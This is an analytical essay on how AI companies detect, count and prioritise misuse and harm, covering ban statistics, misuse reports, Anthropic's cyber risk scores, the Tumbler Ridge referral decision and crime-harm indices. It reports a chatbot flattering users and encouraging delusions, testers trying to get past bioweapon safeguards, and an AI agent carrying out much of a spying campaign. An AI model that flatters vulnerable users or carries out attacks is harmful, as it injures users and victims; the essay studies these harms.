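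One person can also hold many accounts. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who use software to open accounts in bulk, partly to exploit free trials. If 1,000 such operators each opened 5,000 accounts, they could produce 5 million bans. That might help explain why Anthropic received only 398,000 appeals, about 3.5% of the number of bans, since someone with thousands of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal the loss of one. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed. The people who didn't appeal may have been guilty, indifferent or unaware that they could, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

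The severe cases appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It covers cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic writes that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

A single case can involve enormous harm. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa. If the group had used 50 accounts, those accounts would have made up less than 0.0005% of the bans in half a year.

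The seven areas don't include suicide or child abuse, but that is weak evidence of neglect, because Anthropic publishes its child exploitation figures separately and has a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. It is more surprising that the areas include distillation, which hurts Anthropic's business more directly than it hurts the public.

### Why some cases become public

*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), the largest of several misuse reports OpenAI published that year, describes seven operations. Four were covert influence campaigns, two were scams and one seemed to be an attempt by people in China to recruit American officials and analysts. Google's May report focuses on cyberattacks, influence operations, evasion of limits on access to AI models and attacks on AI software.

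The cases companies choose to publish reflect what they think the public should know about, but don't show how much work each harm gets. Suppose investigators shut down 200 scam networks and 10 influence campaigns in six months, and publish two of the scams and four of the campaigns. Influence campaigns would make up 67% of the published cases but under 5% of the investigations. Companies also have good reasons to leave a case out, for example if it closely resembles an earlier one or if publishing it would warn the offender.

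Companies also publish some cases for reasons other than severity. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns that hardly anyone noticed. One blamed data centres for high electricity prices, and the other criticised American tariffs and had links to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI said the campaigns mattered because they revealed the operators' intentions. The company had another reason to publicise them, since they concerned its own reputation and its industry's need for data centres.

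OpenAI learned of some cases from other companies. Meta supplied the lead for a Russian campaign in Africa, and WhatsApp, which Meta owns, supplied the lead behind OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). A platform is more likely to notice fake news pages or scam messages than a user who harms himself after a private conversation with a chatbot. Relying on such leads could steer investigators toward harms that are visible on other companies' platforms.

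Even a thorough investigation may uncover only part of an operation. OpenAI banned one account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They also suggested that the campaign was part of an effort involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which appears in OpenAI's totals as one ban.

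Google has a wider view because its security business, Mandiant, also investigates break-ins at other organisations. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the makers don't yet know about. Google doesn't think the criminals used its Gemini model, in which case it could not have found the exploit by monitoring Gemini alone. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous AI agents.

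### Grading influence by how far it spreads

OpenAI grades influence campaigns on the six-point Breakout Scale from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. A Category 1 campaign stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its own accounts. A Category 3 campaign uses several platforms and shows some signs of reaching real audiences, and a Category 4 campaign gets into mainstream media. The table includes a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and the two grades that Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) reported in October.

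| Campaign | What OpenAI found about its reach | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts about tariffs and OpenAI | Little or no engagement, on one platform | 1 |
| Russian promotion of a supposed institute in Israel | Few views for most posts, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each | Low end of 3 |
| Support for an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post, but some articles in regional news outlets | Low end of 4 |
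| Russian articles about African politics | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page, and articles on African news sites | Low end of 4 |
| Iranian fake journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Russian-run think tank in Latin America | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The scale measures how far a campaign spread, not how much damage it did. In the Latin American case, the operators released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the Bolivian government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. That claim could cause panic, but it would get the same grade as praise for a cult leader that spread equally far.

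The categories measure reach only roughly. An article on a small regional news site can lift a campaign to Category 4 even if only 50 people read it, while a network with tens of thousands of Telegram followers may stay in Category 3. But OpenAI doesn't rely on the category alone. It said the supposed institute mattered mainly because of the infrastructure behind it, including a website filled with other people's research. Of 36 sampled articles linked to the institute's experts, 34 were copies.

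OpenAI's reports give the Argentinian campaign a number on a published scale, but they have no comparable grade for scams, probably because the losses are private. One of the February cases was a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, which OpenAI thinks was defrauding hundreds of people a month. OpenAI's evidence came mostly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggested they were taking thousands of dollars a day. If they took $5,000 a day, victims were losing about $1.8 million a year. That is probably far more damage than the Argentinian campaign did.

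### The distress OpenAI wasn't looking for

In March 2025, OpenAI's leaders began to receive strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Over the following months, some users spent hours a day talking to ChatGPT, which encouraged their delusions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

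OpenAI did not see how widespread the problem was. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and, because the law required it, child exploitation material. They were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

This is the clearest known case of an AI company failing to look for a severe harm, but ease of counting doesn't explain it well, because foreign influence campaigns are also hard to detect and count. More likely, investigators were looking for bad users, as they would on a social media platform. When a chatbot encourages a delusion, the company's own product harms the user, so there may be no offender to ban.

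Some people at OpenAI did see the risk. In 2020, policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how the company's technology answered questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although the study couldn't show that heavy use was the cause.

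The researchers wanted ChatGPT to suggest a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed. OpenAI took it up months later, after reports that some users had suffered badly. The company did not act on weak evidence of a grave harm until the victims became visible, much as happened with child safety at Instagram.

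A preference for numbers played a more obvious part in how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. In April 2025 it tested several versions of an update, and users were most likely to come back daily to one that flattered them. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone warned that this version seemed wrong, but OpenAI released it anyway. It withdrew the update within days and went back to the March version, which also flattered users too much. Anthropic had developed a test for flattery in 2022, but OpenAI had none at the time, and the team's warning might have carried more weight if a test score had supported it.

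OpenAI measured the problem only after it released a new model, GPT-5, in August 2025. In a sample of conversations, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, and possible signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, or about 1.2 million.

These harms are common enough to find by sampling. By the earlier formula for rare events, OpenAI would need to check only about 4,300 users for a 95% chance of finding at least one with signs of psychosis or mania. Recognising the signs is harder. If software wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 healthy users, that would be about 800,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users, more than the 560,000 OpenAI thought might be ill. The 560,000 also include people who would have been ill without ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure how much harm the chatbot caused.

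OpenAI's GPT-5 flatters users less and pushes back against delusions, and an October update was meant to help it calm people in distress. The company now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, suggests breaks and can alert parents if a child plans to hurt themselves. Stanford psychiatrists who tested GPT-5 with the non-profit Common Sense Media found that it detected mental health problems better than the model it replaced, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

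Those improvements hurt the product commercially. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A team working to reduce unhealthy use would then be competing with a target that every manager could check daily.

### Paying to prevent disasters

Anthropic spends money on blocking help with biological weapons, even though nobody can count the epidemics that a safeguard has prevented. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that the classifiers for this account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. If a model cost $1 billion a year to run, 5% would pay for 250 investigators at $200,000 each. A company that worked only on harms it could count would spend almost nothing on biological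 weapons.

Anthropic has also tested such safeguards extensively. In 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the company reported that outside testers had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past a prototype. A later version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and the company had at first considered accepting an even larger increase.

Cyberattacks get similar treatment. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's most capable models have safeguards that block requests for help with ransomware and mass data theft as users make them. Anthropic was also studying what its strongest model could do in an attack before offering it to the wider public.

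This spending is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies neglect harms that are rare and hard to measure. It fits a little better with the idea that they favour harms that are easy to detect. A question about making a dangerous virus can be recognised by its subject, unlike many grooming messages, so the company can count the requests it blocks even though it can't count the attacks it prevents.

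Some critics think it is a mistake to focus on catastrophe. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that a focus on hypothetical dangers ignores harms AI is already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They were criticising the letter rather than any company's budget, but the same argument could apply to a safety team.

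OpenAI's failure to look for distress somewhat supports this criticism. Some of its founders cared deeply about the dangers of advanced AI, yet it had no test for a chatbot that flattered vulnerable users. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that work on catastrophic risks took staff away from mental health. OpenAI was hiring thousands of people in those years and could probably have afforded both.

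Whether the money would do more good elsewhere depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that someone will use a model in an attack that kills a million people, and safeguards halve it. They then save an average of

1,000,000 × (1/100,000 − 1/200,000) = 5 lives a year

If the initial chance is 1 in 1,000, the safeguards save an average of 500 lives a year. If the same money could prevent 50 suicides a year, the safeguards would save more lives only if the initial chance was above 1 in 10,000. Experts could reasonably disagree about that chance by a factor of ten or more, and another year without an incident would do little to resolve the disagreement.

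### Scoring 832 hackers

Anthropic has tried to measure severity directly for one kind of misuse, malicious cyber activity. Guru and colleagues at the company studied 832 accounts it had banned for this between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated systems had found some accounts and investigators had found others. The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

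Guru and colleagues then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or potential impact. They add these factors, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, which makes the whole score zero if any of them is zero.

The table shows the difference for three imaginary users, with ratings from 0 to 1 and equal weights. The product and the average are both out of 100.

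| User | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who makes a dangerous tool by accident | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 60 |
| Criminal with a working tool and no known victim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Criminal with middling ratings throughout | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 22 | 60 |

If the scores were multiplied, anyone who looked only at high scores would miss the first two users. That would be a mistake, because the beginner's tool could still escape and the criminal may have victims whom Anthropic hasn't found. Addition would let them see all three. But it can give a harmless experimenter the same score as an active criminal, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The method is better for choosing which cases to examine closely than for estimating how much damage each one will do.

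The main finding is that counting techniques is a poor way to spot dangerous people. The number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27 squared). Technical skill was barely a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.28 after the researchers had removed skill from the score.

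The user with the maximum score of 100 ran a spying campaign that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025, breaking into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. This attacker used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk users had more than 30. The campaign was exceptional because an AI agent carried out much of it without human help. MITRE's catalogue has no entry for that, so a manager with a chart of techniques would have seen nothing unusual.

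### Is the score any good?

Anthropic built the score, chose the accounts and rated them, so its results need more caution than an outside study's would. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to match to the catalogue, which would often exclude people who tried one thing and gave up, as well as careful attackers who revealed almost nothing. The number of techniques may therefore vary less in the sample than among all attackers, and that alone can make a correlation look weak.

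Let r be the correlation among all attackers, and u the fraction of the original spread in techniques that remains in the sample, measured by standard deviation. If the relationship is otherwise the same at every level, the sample will have a correlation of

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.5 and the selection halves the spread, this comes to 0.28, almost exactly what Guru and colleagues found. So the number of techniques could be a moderately good guide to risk in general and still look like a poor one in this study. But the selection can't explain away the users with more than 30 techniques who got low scores.

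Some of the results may also reflect how the scoring was designed. Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement, in which an intruder goes from one computer in a network to others, was the best marker of a dangerous user. The 54 people who used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. But Anthropic's scoring gives lateral movement one of the highest risk weights, so people who did it were likely to score well above average. The top score has a similar problem, because Anthropic already knew how serious that campaign was when it designed the system.

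An independent test would be fairly simple. Outside experts could rate a random sample of the accounts without seeing Anthropic's scores, or Anthropic could compare the scores with the losses victims later reported. If high-scoring users had not done more damage than low-scoring ones, the score would not help much in setting priorities.

The study also found that the share of users with at least a medium risk score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, since more of them were using Claude inside networks they had already entered. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may also have contributed. A change in which accounts entered the sample could also have raised the share. For example, if the sample had 100 risky users in each period but the number of lower-scoring users fell from 200 to 79, the share would rise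 by the same amount.

Anthropic has since begun expanding its detection of the techniques associated with high scores and developing signals for attacks that AI agents run by themselves. These changes shift its effort toward severe harms, at least as it measures severity. They could also create a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing, in which Anthropic keeps finding people who resemble last year's high scorers and again mistakes dangerous people who use new methods for ordinary users.

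## Why are some grave cases seen but not passed on?

A safety team can find a dangerous user and still fail to prevent the harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in 2025 OpenAI overlooked many users in distress because its investigators were not searching for them. But in June of that year OpenAI's software flagged a user who later committed a mass shooting. Staff reviewed the case, closed the account and decided not to tell the police.

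### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the secondary school. According to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack and confirmed that it had considered a referral the previous June.

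O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave more detail in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then decided whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not tell the police, because they found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI then required for a referral.

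The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public. The letter doesn't give that account's dates or say what she used it for, so we can't tell whether catching it would have changed anything.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. It now accepts that a dangerous user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack to ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it found it today, though she wrote this with hindsight, after eight people had died. She also wrote that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", which may mean before the shooting. If so, the company could have applied the new criteria to users it had already banned for violence. Reviewing 2,000 such users for half an hour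 each would have taken 1,000 hours, or a little over half of one person's working year.

### What a ban finishes

A reviewer can usually tell from a conversation whether it breaks a rule. If it does, the reviewer can close the case with a ban, which the company can count and the user can appeal. It is much harder to tell whether the user is going to hurt someone. A description of a shooting might be part of a novel, an angry fantasy or a plan, and the person writing it may not have decided yet whether to act.

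OpenAI handles most enforcement, including bans for violence, directly with the user. That makes sense for someone who needs a warning, but it doesn't establish whether the user is dangerous. A ban can make that harder to find out, because a user who loses her account stops giving the company information about what she intends. The investigator in the SnickSnack case waited for the police before disabling any accounts, partly because a groomer who knows he has been caught can disappear.

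Leaving a worrying account open would let staff see whether the user's talk of violence becomes more specific. But OpenAI would be serving a possible killer and reading the user's private messages for weeks. A compromise that takes less work would be to ban the user and have someone review the case a month later and look for new accounts. Most of those reviews would find nothing, and none would add to the company's totals.

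### Drift or a hard decision?

The public record doesn't support the idea that reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case settled for a ban because their managers counted bans, which would have made it an example of favouring harms that are easy to count. Staff considered a referral separately from the ban, and OpenAI said its threshold for referral was high because police turning up unannounced can distress a young person and their family.

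The old criteria do suggest a subtler preference for what is easy to check. Reviewers can usually agree on whether a target, a weapon and a date are present, but it is much harder for them to agree on whether someone sounds as if she might act. Reviewers who apply a threshold based on explicit planning will therefore catch people who write down their plans but miss many who don't, even though those people may be just as dangerous.

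Explicit criteria also protect users, though, because without them a referral could depend largely on who read the conversation, just as an arrest can depend on which officer answers the call. OpenAI addresses this by having mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, which should make the looser criteria less arbitrary.

The number of other accounts that looked equally alarming in June 2025 matters most for judging the decision. OpenAI could have referred them all if there were only five, and its failure to do so would look very bad. But if there were 50,000, her account stands out only because we know what she did later. OpenAI could publish a rough figure without revealing anything she wrote.

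### Ten thousand false alarms

The number of similar accounts matters because attackers are so rare. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. A detection rule catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 of everyone else. That sounds extremely accurate, but 1 in 100,000 of nearly a billion people is about 10,000. The rule flags 10,090 users in total, and

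90 / 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

of them are planning an attack. More than 99 out of 100 flagged users are innocent.

A second review by trained staff can improve this a lot. Suppose a lenient review passes on 80% of real attackers and 2% of innocent users, while a strict one passes on 50% of attackers and 0.2% of innocent users.

| Whom the company refers | Attackers referred | Innocent users referred | Share of referrals that are correct | Attackers missed |
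|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the rule flags | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 10 |
| Those who fail a lenient review | 72 | 200 | 26% | 28 |
| Those who fail a strict review | 45 | 20 | 69% | 55 |

The strict review looks best to anyone who judges the company by the accuracy of its referrals, but it misses almost twice as many attackers as the lenient one. The lenient review catches 27 more attackers but also reports 180 more innocent people, about seven for each extra attacker.

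These figures are based on the assumption that reviewers can tell the two groups apart, which is hard if they see only the flagged text. A convincing short story will fool a reviewer for much the same reason it triggered the flag. Reviewers do better with other information, such as the user's earlier conversations, but the company doesn't have some of the most useful facts. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's mother had posted a photograph of a cabinet of guns on Facebook in 2024, Q107 reports. YouTube and Roblox removed accounts linked to the shooter after the attack. The police can combine such information, which is an argument for telling them earlier and letting them help tell the two groups apart.

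### When is a referral worth it?

Whether the police should hear about a case depends on more than how likely the user is to attack. Let p be that probability, H the harm an attack would do, and s the chance that the police prevent it once they know. Reporting an innocent person does W units of harm, and looking into any report costs the police c. A referral is worthwhile when

p × s × H > (1 − p) × W + c

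Suppose an attack does as much harm as 10,000 unnecessary police visits, and the police time used counts as much as one visit, so H is 10,000 and both W and c are 1. If the police prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about, a referral is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.1%. The company should then refer all 10,090 flagged users, since 0.9% of them are planning an attack. A low base rate therefore doesn't justify a high threshold by itself.

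The police couldn't handle so many reports well. At 20 hours each, 10,090 reports would take about 200,000 hours, the work of more than 110 full-time officers. If the police responded with a quick check that prevented only one attack in 100, the break-even probability would rise to about 2%, and referring everyone would no longer be worthwhile. In Takáts's model, banks that report too much similarly make each report less informative. The lenient review's 272 referrals would take about 5,400 hours, the work of three officers, so a second review makes the police more likely to take each report seriously.

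The result also depends on what happens to innocent people. If the police usually start with a conversation, W may be close to 1, and the lenient review is better. But if an innocent person typically spends weeks in jail, W might be 500. The break-even probability is then about 20%, even if the police prevent one attack in five. Each of the 207 extra people referred under the lenient review has only a 13% chance of being an attacker, so the strict review is better. An AI company with users worldwide might reasonably set a lower threshold in countries where the police are careful than elsewhere.

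Reviewing conversations invades people's privacy even when nobody calls the police. In the example, a stranger reads the conversations of 10,000 innocent people. Some of them may be describing violent thoughts that frighten them, and they may stop asking for help if they expect a stranger to read what they write. This would do the most harm to people who turn to a chatbot because they are ashamed to tell anyone else.

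### The people who read the chats

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, conversations in which users plan to harm others go to "a small team" that can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to search.

In the example above, reviewing 10,090 cases at half an hour each would take about 5,000 hours, which three people could manage in a year. But if the software were less precise and wrongly flagged 1 user in 1,000, the team would face a million cases and need about 280 people.

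Falling behind is especially harmful when the danger is imminent. Suppose 1,000 cases arrive each day and the team can review 800. After 30 days the backlog is 6,000, and a new case reviewed in order of arrival will wait more than a week. Putting the most alarming cases first helps only if the software can recognise them, and a user who never states a plan will probably be placed far down the queue. Managers may also give reviewers less time per case. That would favour bans over referrals, because a reviewer in a hurry can establish that someone broke a rule but not how dangerous they are.

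A review team can be small by design rather than through neglect. OpenAI presents limited access as a protection for users, and in its privacy plans it promised that only serious misuse and critical risks might ever reach a "small, highly vetted team". It also plans to encrypt messages on users' devices and detect safety problems automatically. Encryption would keep more conversations private, but reviewers would depend more on what the software escalated and might find it harder to check a user's other conversations for a pattern.

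OpenAI does, however, let people read some of its users' chats. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes paid work that is separate from the review of threats. If OpenAI can find hundreds of people to read real chats for other purposes, a shortage of willing readers can't explain why its threat team is so small. The comparison is imperfect, since judging whether someone may commit murder takes more training, and reading a chat is less intrusive if the reader can't identify the user.

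### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police and other authorities in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. But it gave no figure for an earlier quarter, and didn't say how many users it had reviewed, which countries the referrals went to or how many led to an arrest.

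Two hundred referrals could be too many or too few. They would include about 52 real attackers if 26% were correct, as in the lenient review above, and 138 if 69% were, but they might include almost none. A rise next quarter would be just as hard to interpret, because it could come from more violence, better detection or looser criteria. Anthropic's 193 reports to NCMEC of grooming and similar cases are not a useful benchmark, because they concern different offences and the law requires many of them.

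OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer. The authorities accused the farmer of discussing plans, over two months, to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son.

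If those days were consecutive, the police arrested him around 20 June, before the third quarter began, so his case can't be one of the 200. It may still have saved a child's life. But his lawyer denies that he is guilty, and argues that OpenAI gave investigators what he typed and not ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a great deal, for example if the user was answering questions in a story that the chatbot was helping to write. Sending the whole conversation would take OpenAI almost no effort and give the police a better chance of recognising a mistake.

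Information about an imminent attack may also reach the police too late if it has to pass through an American agency and a foreign ministry first. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. O'Leary also promised better detection of returning offenders and regular checks on the thresholds OpenAI's automated systems use.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to any particular measure, such as referrals by country or the number of banned accounts.

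The most useful figure would be the number of people who carried out a serious attack after OpenAI had flagged them and decided against a referral. It would include Tumbler Ridge, which a count of referrals leaves out. The number would be small and would miss attackers whose accounts nobody connected to them. But OpenAI would learn more about its referral threshold from even one or two such cases a year than from another 200 referrals with unknown results.

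### Between a ban and the police

OpenAI is also adding responses that are stronger than a ban but milder than a police visit. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if the company closes the teenager's account over violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings.

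Alerting a parent avoids the distress that OpenAI feared an unexpected police visit would cause, and a parent can do things that a chatbot company can't, such as locking up guns or calling a doctor. Alerts wouldn't have helped in June 2025, because OpenAI didn't introduce parental controls until that autumn. Alerts also work only if families have linked their accounts, and some parents contribute to the problem.

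An alert must also reach the parents. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on such failures in October. OpenAI uses both software and human reviewers for suicide alerts, so either could cause a failure. If alerts for violence use the same process, they may fail in the same way.

### Lawsuits and duties to warn

Courts and regulators are pressing AI companies to act on what they detect. In June 2026, several American states subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into users' safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). The company was then preparing to go public, which gave it another reason to worry about cases it had missed.

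The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, had already sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that the company's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody had intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the parents are right, this was another case in which software detected the danger but the company had no procedure for acting on it.

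The American law that makes companies report child exploitation doesn't cover plans for a shooting. Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act is broader and requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly if information it learns of makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. But legislators wrote Article 18 for services that store what users post, and private conversations with a chatbot fit that description awkwardly.

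Suspicion is a much lower threshold than credible and imminent planning, so large fines for failing to report could cause the over-reporting that Takáts describes.

Therapists have had a similar duty for decades. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the man, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her about two months later.

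## How can harms of different gravity be compared?

In 2018, Facebook published a formula for the harm that bad content does:

total impact = views of violating content × impact of each view

It is easier to count views than to measure the impact of each one. Schultz, then Facebook's head of analytics, conceded that the company couldn't quantify how the harm of terrorist propaganda compares with that of images of child sexual abuse. It could only sort harms into broad groups and deal with the most dangerous first, an approach he admitted was partly subjective.

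A moderator can use a ranking like this to decide which of two similar posts to review first, but a manager deciding how many people to assign to each kind of harm also needs to judge how much worse one harm is than another. Suppose she moves a reviewer from scam ads to death threats, knowing that 500 more scam ads will get through for each extra threat the reviewer removes. If she is trying to reduce harm, her decision implies that she thinks a threat is at least 500 times as bad as a scam ad, even if the company refuses to write down a number.

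Harm weighting makes such numbers explicit. Each kind of harm gets a severity score, which is multiplied by the number of cases so that different harms can be ranked or added up. Criminologists have tried this since the 1960s, and their methods are more developed than Facebook's formula.

### Days in prison as a measure of harm

In *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index*, Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud measure harm in days of imprisonment. They take each offence's weight from the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales, using the "starting point" for someone with no previous convictions, before a judge considers anything that makes the case more or less serious. If the starting point is a fine, they use the time it would take to earn the money on the minimum wage. A homicide counts for 5,475 days (15 years), a robbery for 365 and a shop theft for 2.

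The table applies their weights to two offences, using their figures for police-recorded crime.

| Offence | Weight in days | Offences, 2002/03 | Offences, 2011/12 | Harm in days, 2002/03 | Harm in days, 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape | 1,825 | 12,925 | 16,038 | 23.6 million | 29.3 million |
| Theft from the person | 20 | 148,488 | 100,588 | 3.0 million | 2.0 million |
| Both | | 161,413 | 116,626 | 26.6 million | 31.3 million |

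The number of offences fell by 28%, but total harm rose by 18%. Weighting can't show whether there were more rapes or whether more victims went to the police. Across nearly all recorded crime, the count fell by 37% and harm by 21% over the same period.

Weighting can also show how concentrated harm is. Sherman and colleagues cite a study of about 25,000 couples in Suffolk known to police for domestic abuse. Fewer than 2%, or about 440 couples, accounted for 80% of the harm. According to the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?*, London's Metropolitan Police uses the index to identify the most dangerous people suspected of violence against women and girls. By March 2025 this had led to charges against 126 people, though the centre doesn't say how many the police would have charged anyway.

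Sherman and colleagues recommend leaving out offences that are found only because police or store detectives went looking, such as drug possession, because extra arrests would make crime appear to rise. A platform that weighted its removals by severity would seem more dangerous whenever its detection improved, so it would do better to weight prevalence or user survey results. Ignoring every case that staff found without a report wouldn't work online, since many groomed children never report anything.

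### Guidelines or actual sentences?

Britain's Office for National Statistics bases its Crime Severity Score on the sentences that courts pass rather than on sentencing guidelines, which it found left out too many offences (ONS, 2016). It calculates each offence's weight by multiplying the share of offenders who receive each kind of sentence by the length of that sentence in days, then adding the results.

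Between 2011 and 2015, for example, 19% of the shoplifters whom courts sentenced went to prison, for an average of 56 days. Another 24% received community orders, which ONS treats as equal to 8 days in prison, and 17% received fines worth about a day's pay. The weight for shoplifting is therefore

0.19 × 56 + 0.24 × 8 + 0.17 × 0.96 ≈ 13

That is more than six times the Cambridge weight. Weights range from 3 for cannabis possession to 7,979 for homicide, according to the Police Foundation (2017).

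Ashby (2017), in *Comparing methods for measuring crime harm/severity*, explains why the two indexes differ. Courts give persistent thieves longer sentences, which raises the average for theft even if each theft does little damage. Police also deal with many minor cases themselves, so the thefts that reach court may be unusually serious. But actual sentences can reflect factors that the starting point leaves out. For instance, burglars who trick their way into homes almost always choose vulnerable victims, and judges take that into account.

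Different indices can give very different results. Rape made up 36.3% of all harm in England and Wales in 2015–16 on the Cambridge weights but only 20.1% on the ONS weights, while domestic burglary made up 2.1% and 16.1% respectively. Ashby calculated that if a quarter of the government's grant to police depended on total harm, switching from one index to the other would change the annual grant by more than £1 million for 33 of the 43 forces.

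Canada's Crime Severity Index also relies on actual sentences. It fell by 5% in 2025, to 75.01, according to Statistics Canada's *Police-reported crime statistics in Canada, 2025* (2026). The plain crime rate fell by only 2.0%, so the average offence became roughly 3% less severe. Yukon Bureau of Statistics' *Police-reported crime statistics in Canada, 2025* (2026) reports that Yukon's crime rate fell by 9.8% and its severity index by 6.1%, so the average offence there became about 4% more severe.

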